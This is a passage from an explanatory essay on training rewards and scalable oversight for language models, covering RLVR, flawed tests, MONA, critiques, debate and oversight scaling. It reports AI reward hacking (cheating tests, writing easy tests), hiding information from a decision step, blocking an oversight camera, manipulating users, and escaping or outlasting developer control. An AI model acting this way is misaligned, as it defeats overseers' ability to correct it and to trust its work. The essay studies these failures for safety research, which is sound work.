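Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with RLVR with their base models, using several model families and training algorithms and tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded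 that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve.

A small example shows how training can help on one measure and hurt on the other. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 95%, but the model now always tries the method that works on A, so B falls to zero. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
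|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Most users would still prefer the trained model, because they see one answer and could not pick the correct one out of 256. The base model may be more useful if a reliable checker is available during use to discard its wrong answers.

Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,000 random guesses at a problem would have a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once. This objection is weaker for programming, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

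Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model used for the KL penalty. As in the earlier example with two rounds of training, each reset allows the policy to move further from where it began. The trained model beat the base model at many values of k, and solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

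A base model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will fail 256 times in a row about 97% of the time. Long training may have made such rare successes common, which would fit the claim that the base model could already produce them. In practice, though, going from one success in 10,000 to one in two is close to gaining a new ability.

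The order of the problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum starts with problems the model can solve and moves on to harder ones. Suppose a problem needs two independent steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so if attempts are made in groups of eight, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct answer. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the whole problem 25% of the time, and a typical group contains two correct answers.

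TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero reached the top level from random play, so a weak starting policy is not always a limit. But every finished game in self-play has a winner to learn from, while a language model that fails a problem eight times gets a reward of zero each time and has no successful attempt to learn from.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add reasoning that the base model lacked. Guo and colleagues describe their results partly as unlocking potential already in the pretrained model. If the starting model, rather than the raters, is the main limit, replacing the raters with automated checks would not remove it.

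### When the check is wrong

An automated check can reject good work or accept bad work. A simple text comparison may mark "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2", and a set of tests may miss the one input that makes a program crash. Because a rule gives the same result every time, its mistakes do not cancel out as raters' random mistakes do, but act like an error that every rater shares.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs. Two are correct but fail because of a badly written test, five are wrong, and one cheats by detecting the test and printing the expected output. Only the cheating program earns a reward. Its advantage is 2.65, while the two correct programs get −0.38, the same as the wrong ones.

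Flawed tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, with tests that check whether a model has fixed them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems where faults were likely, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 or so problems are about 16% of it. Developers use SWE-bench Verified to measure models rather than train them, but training on similar tests would teach a model to avoid some correct solutions.

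Cheating can distort the results even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. A training process that counted the cheating attempts as successes would have rewarded cheating.

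When a reward has several parts, a model may also improve only on the easy ones. Verma reports a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One remedy in the guide is to give the other parts of a reward only when the answer is correct.

Other methods limit the policy's influence over the evidence used to judge it. RLEF, a method for competitive programming, shows the model its results on public tests while it works, but gives the full reward only if the final program also passes hidden tests. ZeroGUI trains agents to operate computer interfaces and uses a separate model to judge success from screenshots. The judge never sees the agent's claim to have finished, and it must reach the same verdict several times before the agent gets a reward.

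When developers discover that a test is wrong, they can correct it and run it again on every answer. Correcting a misconception among raters is slower, because developers have to retrain them and collect new judgements. In both cases, somebody first has to notice the problem, and the reward can keep rising without revealing it.

### Formal proofs

Mathematics has an unusually strict check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. The kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step, whereas checking only the final number can miss bad reasoning.

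Silver and Sutton use Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as their main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated another 100 million while working with a proof checker. The checker could reward proofs unlike any the mathematicians had written. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

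Yang and colleagues describe other systems that use the checker in different ways. Kimina-Prover receives a simple reward when Lean accepts a proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks hard theorems into smaller goals and also receives rewards for following that structure. STP pairs a prover with a second role that invents new theorems for it to prove, so people do not have to supply each one.

The checker cannot test whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all numbers between 5 and 10, but reverses the conditions and writes "above 10 and below 5". No such number exists, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean accepts a one-line proof. A person still has to compare the statement with its intended meaning. A checker may also run out of time on a valid proof, so a proof that doesn't pass may still be correct.

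In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but it does not show how the model was trained, so the proofs alone are not enough to credit these results to RLVR. The evidence for training on a proof checker comes from systems such as AlphaProof, whose developers have described their training signal.

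### Tasks without a reliable check

Most writing, advice and planning tasks have no correct answer to check against. Researchers have tried to extend automated rewards to these tasks by checking whatever parts they can. For a request such as "write a polite reply in under 100 words", a program can count the words, but something else has to judge the politeness. Yang and colleagues describe systems that combine such checks with a learned model, while others have a model score the reply against a written list of criteria.

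Another approach scores the model's reasoning against something a person has already written. In VR-CLI, a method for fiction, the model plans the next chapter of an existing book. A separate language model then measures the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without the plan. Perplexity is lower when a text is easier to predict. A plan that lowers it from 20 to 18, an improvement of 10%, earns 10 points.

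The reward depends on the author's chapter rather than a rater's judgment of the plan, so a plan for a better chapter that goes in another direction may earn nothing. The method can help a model anticipate what a skilled author would do, but it can't detect when the model has a better idea. This automated reward therefore imposes a limit much like the one critics attribute to raters.

Measuring real-world results would avoid this problem, but it would take time. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, whereas a system that recommends exercise may need months to find out whether someone became fitter. It also cannot give the same person eight different plans over the same months to see which works best. Measured results are therefore easiest to use when they arrive quickly and the system can try again with little effort.

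### The dispute over measured results

In Silver and Sutton's plan for grounded rewards, a second learning process uses the user's satisfaction to adjust how the reward combines measured results. Silver suggested on Google DeepMind's podcast that this could make such systems safer. In his example, a system told to make paperclips would stop if it began to distress people, because their distress would change its reward. He added that he did not claim to have all the answers.

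In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that learning from experience could produce superhuman systems, but argues that this plan would make them dangerous. His main objection is that a capable system could raise each of the proposed measurements without doing what the user wanted. For example, it could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker to increase a step count, or bribe the examiner to improve a Spanish exam result.

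According to Byrnes, rewarding user satisfaction does not solve this, because the system could force or manipulate the user into giving positive feedback. Learning the right mixture of signals would not help either, because no method can choose a safe combination if every available one leads to dangerous behaviour.

Developers currently deal with such failures by switching the system off, correcting the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until its developers can no longer stop it.

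He also argues that a correct reward would not be enough. A system that plans ahead chooses between plans using its own learned estimate of their value, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only after the system has acted. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the plan is to copy itself to a computer outside its developers' control.

These arguments rest on reasoning about future systems rather than on experiments. Byrnes limits them to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and considers present language models safer because they pick up much of their behaviour from human text. He also thinks a safe reward probably exists, though he says nobody has found one. His weakest claim is that every combination of signals would be dangerous, which he supports with examples but does not prove. Still, Silver and Sutton's essay is only a sketch,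 and it does not explain how the second learning process would detect that a user had been manipulated.

Replying to a comment on his post, Byrnes suggested that AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, because they could simply penalise lying and cheating. METR's difficulty in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol more than a year later suggests this has been harder than he expected, even for systems he considers relatively safe.

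### Rewarding only what an overseer approves

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") that deliberately keeps human foresight in the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit an early action for a reward that arrives much later, so a policy may learn to prepare a trick several steps in advance. MONA instead rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of whether it is a good step towards the goal. The overseer considers the future, but the eventual outcome never changes the reward for an earlier step.

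The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings:

- A language model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model processed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training led it to hide a sensitive detail about the applicant in its first output, so that it could use the detail in its decision.
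- A simulated agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, while a camera was supposed to stop it after one box. Ordinary training led it to block the camera with a box and then push in more.

MONA avoided these strategies without the overseer having to detect the cheating. In the first setting, a test that checks almost nothing makes it easier for the later program to pass, but MONA does not reward the test-writing step for that later success. It rewards the step only if the overseer thinks the tests are good.

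MONA does not protect against a trick that works in one step. An overseer may approve a single output that is wrong but persuasive, as raters did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The language tasks also had only two steps, so they do not show how well MONA would work on a project that takes weeks.

MONA may also prevent a policy from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand, because its rewards are based on what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If an overseer had given AlphaGo's move 37 a low score, the later win would not have raised it. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton and the MONA researchers use strikingly similar terms to describe effective strategies that people don't understand, though the first group wants to encourage such strategies and the second wants to prevent them. He considers MONA too limiting because he expects very capable systems to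 need long-term goals, but he regards that as bad news.

The policy can still outperform its overseer, because the overseer only has to recognise a good step. Although the policy does not learn directly from outcomes, the overseer can, as backgammon experts did from TD-Gammon's playouts.

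## Helping raters judge what they could not judge alone

Raters may judge better with help, so the argument for a ceiling may be wrong to assume that their judgement is fixed. Backgammon experts changed their minds about a standard opening play after they saw TD-Gammon's playouts, and a second camera would have helped the people who rated the robot hand. In much recent research, AI models provide the help. A model may point out errors to the rater, argue against another model in front of the rater, or take over the rating. Researchers call this field scalable oversight, because they want supervision that still works when AI systems outperform the people supervising them.

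A helper can improve people's judgment even if it is unreliable. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The people did substantially better with the model than either they or the model did alone. They made the final choice, so they could use the model's good suggestions and reject some of the bad ones.

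### Critiques

A critique is a written comment on what is wrong with an output. It shows the rater where to look, but the rater still decides whether the complaint is fair. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of a passage. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

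Raters listed as many flaws as they could find in each summary, with no time limit. Some raters also saw eight critiques written by the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the flaw they had planted.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
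| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Raters' complaints that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence that the help improved raters' judgment, because raters who accepted whatever the model suggested would also have made more complaints. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models can put into words every problem they can detect. They had a model write two summaries of the same passage and compared three measures of quality:

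- Generating: the average quality of the two summaries.
- Discriminating: the quality of the summary that the model itself picks as less flawed.
- Critiquing: the quality of the summary that comes out ahead when the model criticises both and a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are.

Suppose a model's answers score 4.0 on average, 4.4 when the model chooses the best ones, and 4.2 when a person chooses with the help of the model's critiques. The critiques then give the person only half of the improvement the model could have achieved by itself. The researchers found a gap in this direction for summaries, and it was about the same for models of every size. On simpler tasks, the model's own choices also did better on a logic puzzle, but its critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

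A gap like this limits how much critiques can help, because the rater can only use what the model writes. But it doesn't prove that the model has found a specific flaw and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may predict a flaw by recognising the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques that would help people find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output".

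The researchers trained the critic with RLHF too, but a rater who can't find the bug in a program can't easily tell a good critique of it from a bad one. So they had contractors plant subtle bugs in working answers, describe each bug, and then rank critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should mention. When the researchers used only unaltered code, raters agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were much worse.

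Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, and more than 80% of the time when someone had planted them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or even ordinary ChatGPT. According to McAleese and colleagues, this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

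CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Such false alarms matter because most code has no serious bug. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have one, and a critic flags 8 of those 10 but also 30 of the other 90. The rater gets 38 warnings, only 8 of them correct. A rater who trusted them all would mark down 30 good programs, and a policy trained on those ratings would learn to avoid whatever triggered the warnings.

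People working with CriticGPT did better on this measure. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They mostly deleted bad comments and less often added new ones. Digital Trends quotes OpenAI's summary that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

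The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the reply again with the critique beside it, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second rater checked "flawless" replies without critiques, the rating fell substantially in only 6% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CriticGPT had picked out the replies in the first group and its critiques may have swayed the contractors. But picking out suspicious replies is useful, since developers can then have raters check those.

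McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They note that it might not, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. If 100 raters who used to make different mistakes all consult the same critic, they come to share its mistakes.

OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The company's newer code reviewer can search a whole project and run the code, which gives it evidence about the program's behaviour that it couldn't get from reading alone.

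### How a debate might expose a lie

A critique can itself be wrong, so the rater may need a critique of the critique. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a procedure based on this idea, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge decides which one wins. The hope is that when both systems are trained to win, the best strategy for each is to tell the truth.

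A bookkeeping example shows why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries and one debater claims a false total. The opponent asks for a separate total for each half. If these two figures add up to the false total, at least one of them must also be false, and the opponent points to it. After ten rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single entry, which the judge can look up. The judge has caught the lie with ten additions instead of 1,023. A debater who gave the correct total would be safe, because every smaller total would also be correct.

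Results from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, support this idea. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) notes that under idealised conditions, a very limited judge can accurately supervise complex tasks through debate. However, the honest debater has to find the false step. In the ledger, it can do this by adding up each half. In a long argument about economics, it might be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say where the argument fails. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

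### When the judge can't see the text

Most experiments use a looser form of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides which side is more convincing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested it on hard questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, and only the debaters could read the story. They argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total, and a program checked whether their quotations came from the text.

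The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose correctly:

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
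| The whole story | at least 89%, estimated from earlier work | 92.5% |

People judging debates therefore did almost as well as people who had read the story. The debates gave them relevant quotations, chosen by two sides that each had a reason to find what the other left out.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made model judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. The consultancy result resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. The debate result suggests that selecting for persuasiveness can help judges find the truth when each model has an opponent, though Khan and colleagues only selected arguments and did not train the debaters to win.

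When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. Letting the judges ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy.

### When the judge lacks the skill

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges could have understood the text if they had been allowed to read it. A person supervising a much more capable AI may have all the relevant text and still not follow the reasoning. The quotation checker also helped a great deal, because without it a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story without the judge being able to find out.

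Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions. Only three sets came with an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were all language models too, most of them weaker.

| Questions | Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
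|---|---|---|
| With a hidden article | Gemma 7B, the weakest judge | No better |
| With a hidden article | The three stronger judges | Better, but worse than reading the article |
| Text only, nothing hidden | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Text only, nothing hidden | GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Text only, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Text only, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |
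| With images, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The more important comparison is with the judge answering alone, and the only clear benefit over that came when debate gave the judge information from a hidden article. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models might judge debates better with practice, since their training had mostly prepared them to answer questions directly.

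The researchers also had the consultant, or one of the debaters, argue for its own answer, which is closer to how models are normally used. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant's answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

That trade can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 84 times out of 100, and a judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. Of the 90 accepted answers, about 14 (16%) are wrong. If the judge in debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the judge is correct slightly less often, 75% of the time instead of 77%, but only 11% of the accepted answers are wrong. A policy trained on the debate verdicts would get less reward for its mistakes.

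People also seem to have trouble resisting a single persuasive model. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were unsure. False answers were less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and correct.

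These results come from models instructed to argue, while the theory concerns debaters trained against a judge until neither debater can do better. Kenton and colleagues mention promising 2023 results by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic, who trained debaters with reinforcement learning on the same kind of story questions, but with single-turn debates and no human judges.

### Letting a model do the rating

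Some methods use a model instead of people to judge individual replies. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, starts with a short list of principles written by people. A model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to these principles, and developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of replies by the same principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness.

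In the self-rewarding models that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy writes several replies to a prompt, scores them itself, and then trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies. This loop adds no new facts about the world, but it can still improve the model because a model may recognise a good reply more reliably than it writes one, as Saunders and colleagues found for summaries. In that case, training helps the model produce what it could already recognise. Once it writes as well as it can judge, training on its own scores will stop helping unless its judgement improves too.

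Rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular question, bring in outside knowledge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rubric from a reference answer and mark each item as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. Experts can also write the criteria directly, as the physicians did for HealthBench. A model then checks each reply against the rubric.

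Suppose a question describes chest pain. An expert's rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining that the symptoms suggest a heart attack, and 1 for being brief. A short reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance but doesn't explain why earns 6 of the 9 points, for a reward of 0.67. The scoring model can check whether a reply mentions an ambulance without knowing how to treat a heart attack, so the expert's rubric can be used to score thousands of replies that the expert never reads.

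Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check of the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics. It cites work in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

A rubric can't score what its author left out. A reply gets no extra credit for noticing a dangerous interaction between two drugs that nobody thought to list, and no penalty for a dangerous falsehood that nobody thought to forbid. Gunjal and colleagues warn the model in its instructions that the reference answer may not be exhaustive.

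### Judges that share the policy's blind spots

How much a model judge adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose a policy answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A judge that would also get 80 right answers each question for itself, and approves the policy's answer if the two agree. The result depends on how many of the policy's 20 mistakes the judge would also make:

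| Policy's mistakes that the judge shares | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right | Similarity of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 68 | 94% | 0 |
| 10 of 20 | 80 | 87.5% | 0.375 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 | 80% | 1 |

In the first row, the policy and the judge make mistakes independently, and the judge's approval is good evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, the judge is just as accurate but approves everything, so the policy can't learn anything from its verdicts.

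The last column uses a measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of yes-or-no questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to questions with more than two options and to models that give a probability for each option.

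They then had nine models judge answers from a range of other models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Capable models may resemble capable judges and also answer more questions correctly, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Similarity still predicted higher scores, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

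Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. They report that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. If this continues, a judge from a rival company will provide less protection than it seems to, because it may miss the same errors.

Training can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator develop together, they may adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stalls or falls. A self-rewarding model that scores long sentences highly will write more of them and give itself higher scores. Detecting this would require an outside check, such as a human reader or a test of the facts.

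### How oversight changes with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. Models played four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena rating and its skill in each role by how often it won.

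They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable. On this scale, a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons.

| Game | What the overseer had to do | What changed with more capable models | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
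| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improved, escaping AIs mostly did not | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but its 51.7% may be hardly better than guessing. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on Kenton and colleagues' set-up, which offered two answers, and a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

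These estimates assume that developers can close the gap in steps. A trusted model oversees one slightly more capable than itself, and if that succeeds, the new model becomes the overseer for the next step. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are easier, but closing the same gap takes more of them.

The best number of steps depends on the overseer's head start, meaning how much better a model is at overseeing than an equally capable model is at evading it. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability:

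| Steps | No head start | 400-point head start | 800-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Breaking the problem into steps makes things worse unless there is a head start. With a head start, a few steps help a lot, but after a certain point each extra step adds more risk than it removes.

The games leave out much of what matters in training. The overseers were all models, so the results don't show how well people would do. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests, and a person could often have seen them easily. More capable attackers were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but not at hiding it. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, which is very different from a real escape. The debates assumed that the two sides would oppose each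 other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The formula also treats a single failure as fatal, but a rater who misses some errors may still give a policy useful training.

### Whether help removes the ceiling or moves it

The strongest argument that help can raise the ceiling indefinitely starts from the ledger. The judge needs ten rounds to catch a lie with 1,024 entries, 20 with a million, and 30 with a billion. If every difficult judgement could be broken down this way, a person whose abilities never changed could supervise work of almost any size by checking only simple steps.

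The models that help raters also improve along with the models being judged. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, a proposal in which models trained on human preferences help to train more capable models, which help to train the next ones. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this in experiments with summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise those summaries improved faster. Raters could keep up with the models for as long as that continued.

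The strongest argument that help only moves the ceiling is that many judgements never come down to a fact the rater can look up. Two models could argue for hours about whether a new tax will reduce poverty in ten years without reaching a fact that settles it today. Even when a problem does break down into steps, the honest model may not be able to find the flawed step. And a rater who accepts a critique they can't check is in effect letting the critic decide. The reward can then only be as good as the critic, and it will reflect any mistakes the critic shares with the policy.

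So far, the experiments fit this second case better. Help worked best when it gave people evidence they could check, such as a verified quotation or the location of a bug, and debate helped little when judges lacked the skill to answer the question themselves. But the debaters in those studies were models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had trained them to debate. McAleese and colleagues describe a more direct test, which they considered too expensive to run. It would involve training one policy on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then comparing the code the two policies write.
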